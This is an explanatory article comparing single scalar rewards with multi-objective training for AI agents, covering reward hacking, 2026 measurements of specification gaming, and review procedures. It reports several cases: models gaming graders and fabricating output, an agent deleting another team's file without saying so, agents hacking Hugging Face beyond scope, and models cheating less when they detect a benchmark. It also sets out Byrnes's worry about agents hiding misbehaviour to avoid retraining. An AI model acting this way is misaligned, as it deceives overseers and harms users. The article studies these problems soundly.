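# Single scalar objectives versus diverse objectives in training AI agents

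## Training on a reward, and what goes wrong when the reward is a proxy

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use it to teach language models mathematics and coding. An agent is a system that works through a task by taking one action after another.

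The score is usually a single number, called a scalar reward, and training tries to maximize its total. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sound basis for training agents. Some hold that one number can represent any goal. Critics want to keep several objectives separate, or to train many different behaviours instead of one best behaviour. Much of the argument is about a practical difficulty: developers can only reward what they can measure, which is often not quite what they want.

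### How a reward shapes behaviour

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, explains the method with a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives a reward of +1 when the mug reaches the sink and −1 when it breaks. It can grip the mug by the handle, which breaks it one time in ten, or by the rim, which breaks it half the time. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses between these two actions. In practice, the policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into a probability for each action. At the start, both probabilities are 50%.

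An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward collected. Handle grips earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and rim grips earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the untrained robot averages 0.4. In a simple version of the training, the procedure compares each attempt's return with that average, then adjusts the network slightly to make the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Handle grips beat the average more often than rim grips, so their probability rises. When the robot uses the handle 90% of the time, its average return is 0.72, and this approaches 0.8 as the probability of a rim grip approaches zero. The designers' reason for putting +1 on the sink plays no part in the calculation.

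In longer tasks, an agent receives many rewards at different times, and designers often give later ones less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps adds 0.729 to the return. The value of a policy π, written *J*(π), is the average return from following it, and training searches for policies with a higher *J*.

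Language models go through the same loop. The action is a piece of text or a command to a computer, and the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as tests that the model's code must pass. Where no check exists, developers may use a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is.

### The proxy and the true objective

The people who build a cleaning robot want a clean house with everything where it belongs. No sensor measures this true objective, so they might reward the robot for reducing the clutter that its camera can see. Reducing visible clutter is then a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the true one. Dharna and colleagues point out that the robot can do this by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Scoring well on the stated objective while failing the intended one is called specification gaming or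 reward hacking.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent that the company trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets laid out beside the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect this goal and used it as the reward.

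The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The case is instructive because the training worked. According to OpenAI, staying in the lagoon earned more reward than was possible by finishing the race normally, so a stronger learner would have had no reason to leave. The rewards for targets had changed which policy was best. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the race to illustrate reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal that it would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from.

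Researchers had seen similar results before. In 2002, a search procedure meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. But the boat is the example that later papers cite, and Clark and Amodei concluded from it that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". One remedy they proposed was training on many similar games, so that the agent might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They also recognized that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

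### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Take a set of policies and two reward functions, a proxy and the true one. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

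This means that some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

One example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
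|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

The proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair because a robot that switches from the upper policy to the lower one gains a point of proxy reward but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's true reward. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

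Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When the set includes every policy that may choose its actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Random policies can shift those frequencies by any small amount. If two sets of weights differ in more than scale, some shift will therefore raise expected return under one and lower it under the other, unless no shift changes the return under one of them.

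The result is weaker evidence against proxies than it may seem, because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no actual training run would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test closer to practice. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard a slightly wrong reward can be harmless, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is. Skalse and colleagues cite one such experiment from 2022, in which researchers built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them produced reward hacking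 in five.

The wider pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. A measure that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they optimise the measure. For example, a university may reject its best-qualified applicants to look selective. In reinforcement learning, the true return and the proxy return often rise together at first, and then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising.

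### How common specification gaming is in current models

The boat was a small agent in a toy world, so its behavior doesn't establish whether large language models have the same problem. Several studies in 2026 tried to measure this.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tests models that reason at length before they answer. It defines gaming as an action that scores highly under the evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. The researchers built eight settings in which gaming was easy. In one, the model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another, a model playing a salesperson could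 reach its quota only by logging invalid sales.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most and the two Claude models least. These models are now old, but the findings about the cause are more durable. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the starting model. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with much of the training being coding problems with automatic checks. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models got too little done in the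 harder settings to cheat in them. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or giving it a way to abandon the task, lowered the rates but not to zero.

News reports in December 2026 said that the newest models cheat far less. They relied on results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another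 team was using, and finished without reporting it.

The tracker mainly compares developers with one another. It is weaker evidence that gaming has declined over time, although Google's three figures are consistent with a decline. A low rate on one test also doesn't mean that a model will have a low rate on others. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% with Gray Swan. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a different set of tests and found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5.

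That post also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment built to tempt models into a shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work by one researcher, who calls them tentative. If they hold up, some of the recent improvement on benchmarks reflects models recognising a benchmark.

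Other agents' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on groups of agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's submission. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

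Specification gaming still occurs, and there is fairly good evidence that training on rewards encourages it. The rate for a late-2026 model can be below 1% or above 60%, depending on who made it and the setting it runs in.

### Three meanings of "diverse"

Critics of the single reward often recommend diversity, and they use the word for three different things.

The term "diverse objectives" can refer to reward signals. For example, a cleaning robot might receive one number for tidiness, another for breakages and a third for electricity use. A list of these numbers is a vector reward. If the designers add the numbers up before the learner receives them, the reward is a scalar.

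Diversity can refer to behaviours. A laboratory might train fifty policies that each clean the same house differently, or one policy with a wide repertoire. All of these policies could learn from the same scalar reward.

Diversity can also refer to training tasks, as when an agent trains on thousands of houses and chores. An agent that practises on a thousand games and receives a single score in each has varied tasks but only one kind of reward. Evidence that one kind of diversity helps is therefore not evidence that the others do, though claims in this field often conflate them.

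There are four positions on these choices. Defenders of the scalar reward hold that maximising one well-chosen number can produce every ability that intelligence requires, and their boldest claim is the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Advocates of multi-objective training answer that people want several things that conflict, and that a single number hides the trade-offs from the people who should decide them. A third group, which came out of research on evolution and open-ended search, would give up the fixed goal and collect many different behaviours, though measures of variety are also numbers that a search can game. A fourth group questions the premise, which the other three tend to share, that an agent's goal is the reward it was trained on. They hold that reward shapes a policy during training and that the finished agent may have different goals.

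## The case for one scalar reward

Defenders of the scalar reward make one claim about goals and another about intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the claim about goals, which is known as the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. If so, every task has some reward under which the best policy does what the designers want, although they may never find that reward. Theorists have since worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds and identified goals that violate them.

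The claim about intelligence comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), written by four DeepMind researchers, including Sutton. Its reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and planning, serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A footnote distinguishes this from the reward hypothesis, and a person can accept either without the other. Testing the reward hypothesis means starting from a goal and looking for a reward that expresses it, whereas testing the reward-is-enough hypothesis means starting from almost any reward and looking at the abilities an agent needs to maximise it.

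In the reward-is-enough hypothesis, Silver and colleagues expect perception or language to appear without anyone rewarding it, because the agent needs it to collect some other reward. They set aside a trivial version of the hypothesis, in which a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding it directly, such as by rewarding an agent for naming objects correctly.

### From pebbles to a corporation

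The best-known example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. At first, it only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find its way to pebble beaches, store what it gathers, and learn how waves and tides move pebbles around. It could also persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry rock and shape new pebbles, invent better machinery, or build a corporation that collects pebbles. Skills such as persuasion and engineering appear because they bring in more pebbles, even though the agent is never rewarded for them directly.

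The argument starts with an empirical claim that earning more reward in a rich environment takes many different skills. If so, a policy that earns the most reward possible has those skills almost by definition. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful learner would acquire them in practice through trial and error. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

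The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that already collects pebbles well on one beach may gain nothing from a small step toward founding a company, because its first clumsy attempts at persuasion bring in no pebbles. The hypothesis could therefore be right about the best policy and still poorly predict the policies that training finds.

The position is attractive because of how it deals with the relations between abilities. AI researchers traditionally gave each ability its own objective, such as labelling images correctly or parsing sentences, and then struggled to fit the abilities together. Under a single reward, an ability develops only as far as it helps the agent earn reward, and in a form that works with the others. Silver and colleagues point out that the harm from failing to spot a crocodile depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming. A standard image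 classifier treats the two errors alike, because it is trained only to make as few labelling errors as possible. They make a similar point about social intelligence. Game theorists often define good play as an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An agent that maximises its own reward can do better by exploiting other players' mistakes.

"Reward is Enough" also argues that the abilities an agent develops hardly depend on which reward its designers pick. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to see, climb, remember where it hid its nuts, and mislead rivals about the location. A squirrel that maximises its survival time or its number of offspring needs much the same abilities.

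This robustness makes intelligence easier to build but doesn't help anyone direct it. If nearly any reward can produce intelligence, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its reward was a good one. The pebble collector with its own corporation would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would also cause a lot of trouble for people who didn't want the pebbles. For the same reason, the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis, which is about what agents become able to do, not whether their designers will like it.

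### One number for several objectives

People usually want several things from an agent. Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, trade-offs between short-term and long-term outcomes, or a preference for caution. The reward can also come from a person, through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire, which covers goals that people can recognise but can't define.

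Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each object it puts away, and loses 0.5 points for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses and 20 for each object it breaks. Its designers could instead have set the penalty for breaking an object at 5.

| Policy | Objects put away | Breakages | Electricity (kWh) | Return if a breakage costs 20 | Return if a breakage costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
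| Fast | 40 | 1 | 2 | 19 | 34 |
| Careful | 30 | 0 | 3 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

The robot learns to be careful under the higher penalty and fast under the lower one. Tidiness still conflicts with avoiding breakages, and the designers decided the tradeoff when they chose the weights. A defender of the scalar can reply that somebody had to decide it, because the robot can clean the house in only one way at a time.

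Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as one of several special cases of reward maximisation, alongside problems that involve risk or human feedback. They argue that a method built for one special case usually doesn't carry over to others, whereas a solution to the general problem would solve them all, so they favour working on the general problem. This argument works only if a single reward can express what people want from several objectives, so this part of the case for reward-is-enough relies on the reward hypothesis. Peter Vamplew and colleagues dispute that assumption in a reply to the paper.

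### Evidence from games

The best evidence for using a single scalar reward comes from board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

Earlier researchers divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective and method, but combining the parts proved very difficult. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero learned them all together. It discovered new openings and learned how to balance influence over the board against secure territory, a balance nobody had satisfactorily defined. It also played safe when ahead, because a win by half a point earns the same +1 reward as a win by fifty. A program in the lead therefore benefits from giving up points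 to make the win more certain. The same algorithm learned about king safety and piece mobility when applied to chess.

These results show that a single sparse reward can produce a wide range of skills. But Go is unusually well suited to this approach, partly because its rules define winning. The measured objective is the same as the true one, so the agent has no gap to exploit. In some games, such as CoastRunners, the two differ.

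Exact rules also make experience easy to generate. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go without error, and AlphaZero used the rules to look ahead before each move. A robot that learns to handle mugs by trial and error, by contrast, has to break some. Self-play also keeps the task difficult but possible, because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, but few tasks outside games offer this advantage.

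AlphaZero also trained a separate network for each game. It is therefore evidence for a general training method, but much weaker evidence that a single reward leads to a general agent. Silver and colleagues themselves call their examples far narrower than the environments animals face.

### A reward that the user steers

Silver and Sutton acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents of this kind had not moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Language models had become far more general by imitating an enormous quantity of human writing. This is a difficulty for the 2021 conjecture, since the most general systems owed much of their breadth to human data.

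Silver and Sutton argue that imitation and human ratings both limit how good an agent can become. A person who rates health advice before anyone has tried it can't reward an idea whose merit they don't see. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a cooking assistant from whether people enjoyed the cake. One of their examples of learning from consequences is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, so AlphaProof doesn't show whether the method works on messier problems.

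Outside mathematics, it is hard to decide which measurement to reward. There are many to choose from, including exam results, energy use, profits and "likes". Silver and Sutton think that maximising any one of them might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they concede that an agent that maximises only one measurement doesn't look like a general-purpose assistant that people can give any goal they want.

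They propose making the reward function itself a neural network. A user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and the network uses what the user has said and measurements from the environment to output a single number. For a fitness goal, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For learning Spanish, it might depend on exam results. The agent trains to maximise the total of these numbers. Meanwhile, users report how satisfied they are, and a second training process uses their reports to adjust the reward network.

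The reward is *r* = *f*<sub>φ</sub>(*u*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>), where *u* is what the user has said, the *x*'s are the measurements and φ is the network's adjustable settings. The inner process changes the agent's policy to raise the total of *r*, while the outer process changes φ to raise the user's satisfaction. Suppose the network at first gives most of the weight to steps, and the agent learns to send its user out on late-night walks. The step count rises, the user sleeps badly and complains, and the outer process shifts weight from steps to sleep.

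The agent still learns from a scalar, even though dozens of measurements may go into it. The network is a more flexible scalarisation than the robot's fixed weights because it can change with the user's goal and with experience. The agent can't tell from the number alone whether poor sleep or too few steps lowered it, whereas a vector reward would preserve that information. Silver and Sutton add that one can regard the user's feedback as the single overall reward and the network as a means of maximising it. On that reading the top-level reward is also a scalar, and it is a proxy, since a user can be satisfied with an assistant that flatters.

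Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this programme. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to start it in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience, without pre-training. Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July to start his own laboratory and build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

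Most AI companies start from a language model and then add reinforcement learning. An agent that became generally capable without human text would be much stronger evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis than anything in the 2021 paper. Investment in building such an agent shows only that some investors expect the approach to work.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become extremely capable, but he objects that Silver and Sutton have no workable plan for making them want what people want.

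Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises some function of its user's heart rate, sleep and steps would do best by taking control of the user's life and forcing the user to exercise, and would also benefit from stopping anyone from interfering. He expects a similar problem with every other combination of measurements. If every reward the network can produce is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, a clever way of choosing among those rewards doesn't help.

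Byrnes also expects the problem to stay hidden for a long time. When an agent misbehaves today, developers change its reward and train it again. He thinks this will keep working, and keep producing impressive products, until agents can plan well enough to foresee the correction. If such an agent wants something its developers don't, being switched off or retrained would be an obstacle, and it could avoid both by behaving well while they watch.

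Byrnes thinks that dropping human data makes this worse. Today's language models pick up much of their ordinary decency from the human writing they imitate, whereas an agent that learned everything from reward would be kind only when kindness was rewarded. He believes that a safe reward function probably exists, perhaps one modelled on whatever makes people care about each other, but says that nobody yet knows how to write it.

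The best available reply is in Silver and Sutton's discussion of risks. Their reward function can change. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, the outer process would respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward long before the Earth's resources ran out. People already manage one another this way, setting targets and revising them when somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton also expect slow real-world experiments to limit how fast an agent can improve itself, which would leave more time for corrections. They say that none of this guarantees an agent whose goals match people's.

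The reply works well for mistakes that people notice and can undo, which describes nearly all the specification gaming on record. It doesn't address the case that worries Byrnes most, in which the agent has a reason to keep people from noticing. Signs of concern are one more measurement, and an agent can reduce them by fixing the problem or by hiding it. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, a finding by peralice that is already a faint hint of this difficulty. People who relied on tests with such prompts to correct the model would have missed much of its cheating.

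### Simple metrics in narrow domains

The economist Daron Acemoglu also defends simple measures, though not as a way to build general intelligence. He wrote *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while pursuing an assigned task, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

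Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. They reward user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, which are all imperfect measures, and the models learn to cheat and flatter. He suspects that the damage spreads because companies retrain the whole model for each new skill, so learning to score well at coding might distort how it behaves elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", but admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure of this explanation.

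His remedy is to use simpler measures that are harder to game, and to confine each model to a well-defined domain such as legal work. In effect, he wants to return AI to conditions more like those of Go, where a designer can check that the measure matches the goal. This gives up the generality that Silver and Sutton want, and the pebble example shows why the two aims conflict. A rich environment teaches an agent many abilities because it contains so many ways to earn reward, including some that the designers never thought of and wouldn't have allowed.

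A narrow domain isn't enough, though. Coding is fairly narrow and has automatic checks, yet Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the largest increases in gaming there after reinforcement learning. Much of Acemoglu's proposal therefore depends on finding measures that are hard to game, and legal work has few obvious candidates. A program can check whether a cited case exists, but it may take years to learn whether the advice was sound.

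The economist Joshua Gans opposes restricting AI to safe domains. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he argues that most present uses of AI would never have appeared if companies had done this, and that such limits would leave experimentation to a few. He would rather deal with harms as they arise, much as societies have learned to live with people's faults. His approach, like Silver and Sutton's reply to Byrnes, assumes that the harms will be visible and small enough to repair.

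## The case for keeping several objectives separate

Silver and colleagues treat a task with several objectives as a special case of maximising one number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. The twelve researchers, led by Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia, published it in a journal in 2022. They agree that maximising reward can produce intelligence, but dispute that the reward should be a single number. They point out that an agent built for any number of rewards can also handle one, whereas the reverse isn't true.

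In their reply, Vamplew and his co-authors argue that the ability to weigh conflicting objectives is central to intelligence, and that maximising a scalar won't necessarily produce it. They also argue that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, it would be an unacceptably risky way to build it. They concede that a scalar is enough for some abilities, including imitation and the beginnings of language. The disagreement goes back to at least 2015. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton told them after a talk that year that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

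### How an agent learns from a vector reward

Suppose the designers of a delivery robot care about speed, energy use and harm to pedestrians. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the robot receives a vector reward **r** = (*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub>) at each step. The value of a policy is also a vector, **V**<sup>π</sup>, which lists the average return for each objective.

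The table shows four policies that the robot might learn. Each of the last three columns combines a policy's results into one number. Each policy loses 1 point per minute, 1 point per 10 watt-hours, and *c* points for each contact with a pedestrian per thousand deliveries.

| Policy | Minutes per delivery | Energy (Wh) | Contacts per 1,000 deliveries | Utility if *c* = 0.5 | Utility if *c* = 1 | Utility if *c* = 2 |
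|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 8 | −20 | −24 | −32 |
| Economical | 16 | 30 | 4 | −21 | −23 | −27 |
| Cautious | 18 | 45 | 1 | −23 | −23.5 | −24.5 |
| Hesitant | 17 | 50 | 5 | −24.5 | −27 | −32 |

Nobody has a reason to choose the hesitant policy, because the economical one is better on all three objectives. The other three policies form the Pareto front, and ranking them requires a utility function, *u*, which turns a vector of values into one number. The fast policy is best when *c* is 0.5, the economical one when *c* is 1, and the cautious one when *c* is 2. A utility function can also express a rule with a threshold, such as "the fastest policy with no more than two contacts", which a weighted sum can't always reproduce.

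A multi-objective agent therefore also ends up comparing single numbers. But as Vamplew and colleagues explain, it does the scalarisation itself, after receiving the separate rewards, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning scalarisation happens before the agent receives anything.

If the designers know the utility function and don't expect it to change, the robot needs only one policy. Otherwise, they can use multi-policy learning, which prepares a set of policies for people to choose from later. The robot doesn't have to start again for each policy, because the record of each trip contains the time, the energy and any contacts, and the training procedure can score that trip under many different weightings of the three.

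A common method is to train one network that takes the weights as an input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, did this with a humanoid robot that learned to get up from the floor. The two objectives were to save energy and to withstand pushes. During training, the program drew weights at random and gave them to the network along with the sensor readings. Each objective had a separate network, called a critic, that predicted its return. The program calculated how much better or worse each action turned out than each critic had predicted, multiplied these differences by the weights and added them up. It then made actions with a positive total more probable. Another critic, which the weights didn't affect, covered the basic task of standing up.

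After training, an operator could change the weights while the robot was moving. In simulation, with all the weight on saving energy, the robot used 463 joules on average and stayed standing after 62% of strong pushes. With all the weight on withstanding pushes, it used 666 joules and stayed standing after 97%. Equal weights gave 518 joules and 76%, better on both measures than a conventional policy with fixed weights (550 joules and 69%). Li and colleagues also found that the network did about as well at a given setting as a policy trained only for that setting. However, their design is mainly suited to two objectives.

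### What separate objectives offer

The first argument for keeping objectives separate is that real tasks involve conflicts that somebody has to settle. A self-driving car has to trade travel time and energy against the risk of harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually handle such conflicts, using a reservoir as an example. They set a large penalty for floods, a reward for electricity and a penalty for failing to irrigate farms, train an agent, look at what it does, and change the numbers until the result seems acceptable.

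Hayes and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the reply to Silver, call this process semi-blind. Doubling the reward for electricity may not double the output, and the engineers never see most of the alternatives and end up making a decision that belongs to a government. Hayes and colleagues would rather show the government a set of policies and their consequences. They cite two studies of a machine clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies from several utility functions and found some better ones.

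Second, Vamplew and his co-authors argue that priorities change. A city might decide after an accident that pedestrian safety matters more than it had thought. An agent that has learned about every objective can switch policies at once, whereas one trained on a single weighted sum has to learn again. They claim that an agent that observes only a scalar can't easily switch as quickly.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) qualify that claim in *One Policy, Many Styles*. They trained simulated humanoid robots to adjust five features of their walk, such as arm swing and smoothness, and gave every robot the desired weights as an input. In one version, the program added up the weighted rewards first, so the learner received only a scalar. In the others, the learner kept a separate value estimate for each objective and combined the objectives later.

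The scalar version also adapted to new weights. In one of the two simulation systems, it scored about three times as high as the others on a standard measure of the range and quality of trade-offs, and earned nearly twice as much reward for the basic walking task. In the other system, the versions with separate estimates offered the better range. Separate estimates gave more precise control in both systems, with changes to one feature disturbing the others less. Quick adaptation therefore seems to depend more on training with many different weights than on giving the learner a vector. But the designers still need to measure each objective separately so that they can recalculate the sum when the weights change.

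A third argument is that keeping objectives separate lets an agent explain its decisions more clearly. Hayes and colleagues imagine that a household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. A scalar agent might answer that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451. A multi-objective agent could answer that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely.

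The second answer helps the owner find the mistake. If the dog was asleep in another room, the robot's estimate of the risk was wrong. If the estimate was right but the owner would have been happy to take that risk, the utility function was wrong. But these explanations are only as accurate as the robot's estimates, and they leave out anything the designers didn't include as an objective.

Keeping values separate might also help an agent detect when it should ask for help. Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. The system identifies the parrot as an animal but has never weighed an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. It could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people would want, and then call a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line,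 the system has to act immediately, and people review its decision afterwards.

A scalar agent can also estimate its uncertainty, but a system that keeps its predictions separate from its utility function can distinguish doubt about what will happen from doubt about what people want. Only the second kind of doubt is a reason to ask them. The factory example is a thought experiment, and a system that was confident about the wrong trade-off wouldn't ask anyone.

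### The review-and-adjust cycle

Vamplew and his co-authors combine these arguments in a procedure called review-and-adjust. The agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, and the agent carries it out. An overseer reviews the results both regularly and after accidents.

In the delivery example, the company could show the city council the table of policies, and the council might choose the economical one. After a month, the council and the company review the robots' records. What they do next depends on what went wrong:

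- The council may find that four contacts per thousand deliveries are more than residents will put up with. It switches the robots to the cautious policy, which they have already learned.
- The records may then show three contacts per thousand under the cautious policy, when the robots had predicted one, because they brake badly in the rain. The objectives are still right but the value estimates are wrong, so the robots need more training in wet weather.
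- Wheelchair users may complain that waiting robots block the ramps at crossings. None of the three objectives covers this, so the designers have to add a fourth and train the robots again.

Hayes and colleagues give a similar example of a missing objective. A traffic-control agent treats pollution across a district as one quantity, until a map shows that the air around a school is especially bad. The designers then split the objective in two, one for the whole district and one for sensitive places such as schools.

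The agent can adapt immediately only to changes in priority among things it already measures, and a vector reward can leave out something the designers care about, just as a scalar can. Vamplew and his co-authors allow the overseer to be a person, the system itself or another AI, but the review cycle offers much less protection when the system reviews its own decisions.

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested the selection step on a real robot in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*. They used language models to turn ordinary requests into weights for a policy the robot had already learned. The weights covered efficiency, speed, and distance from people and from objects. When the researchers asked the robot to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres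 in a kitchen. These figures come from five runs in each condition.

The requests had side effects. A request for efficiency in the kitchen shortened the robot's path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14. Someone who asks for efficiency may well want a quick trip, so specifying what one wants is still a problem with separate weights. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights could also change unexpectedly if a language model hallucinated a person or missed a real one.

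### The argument from biology

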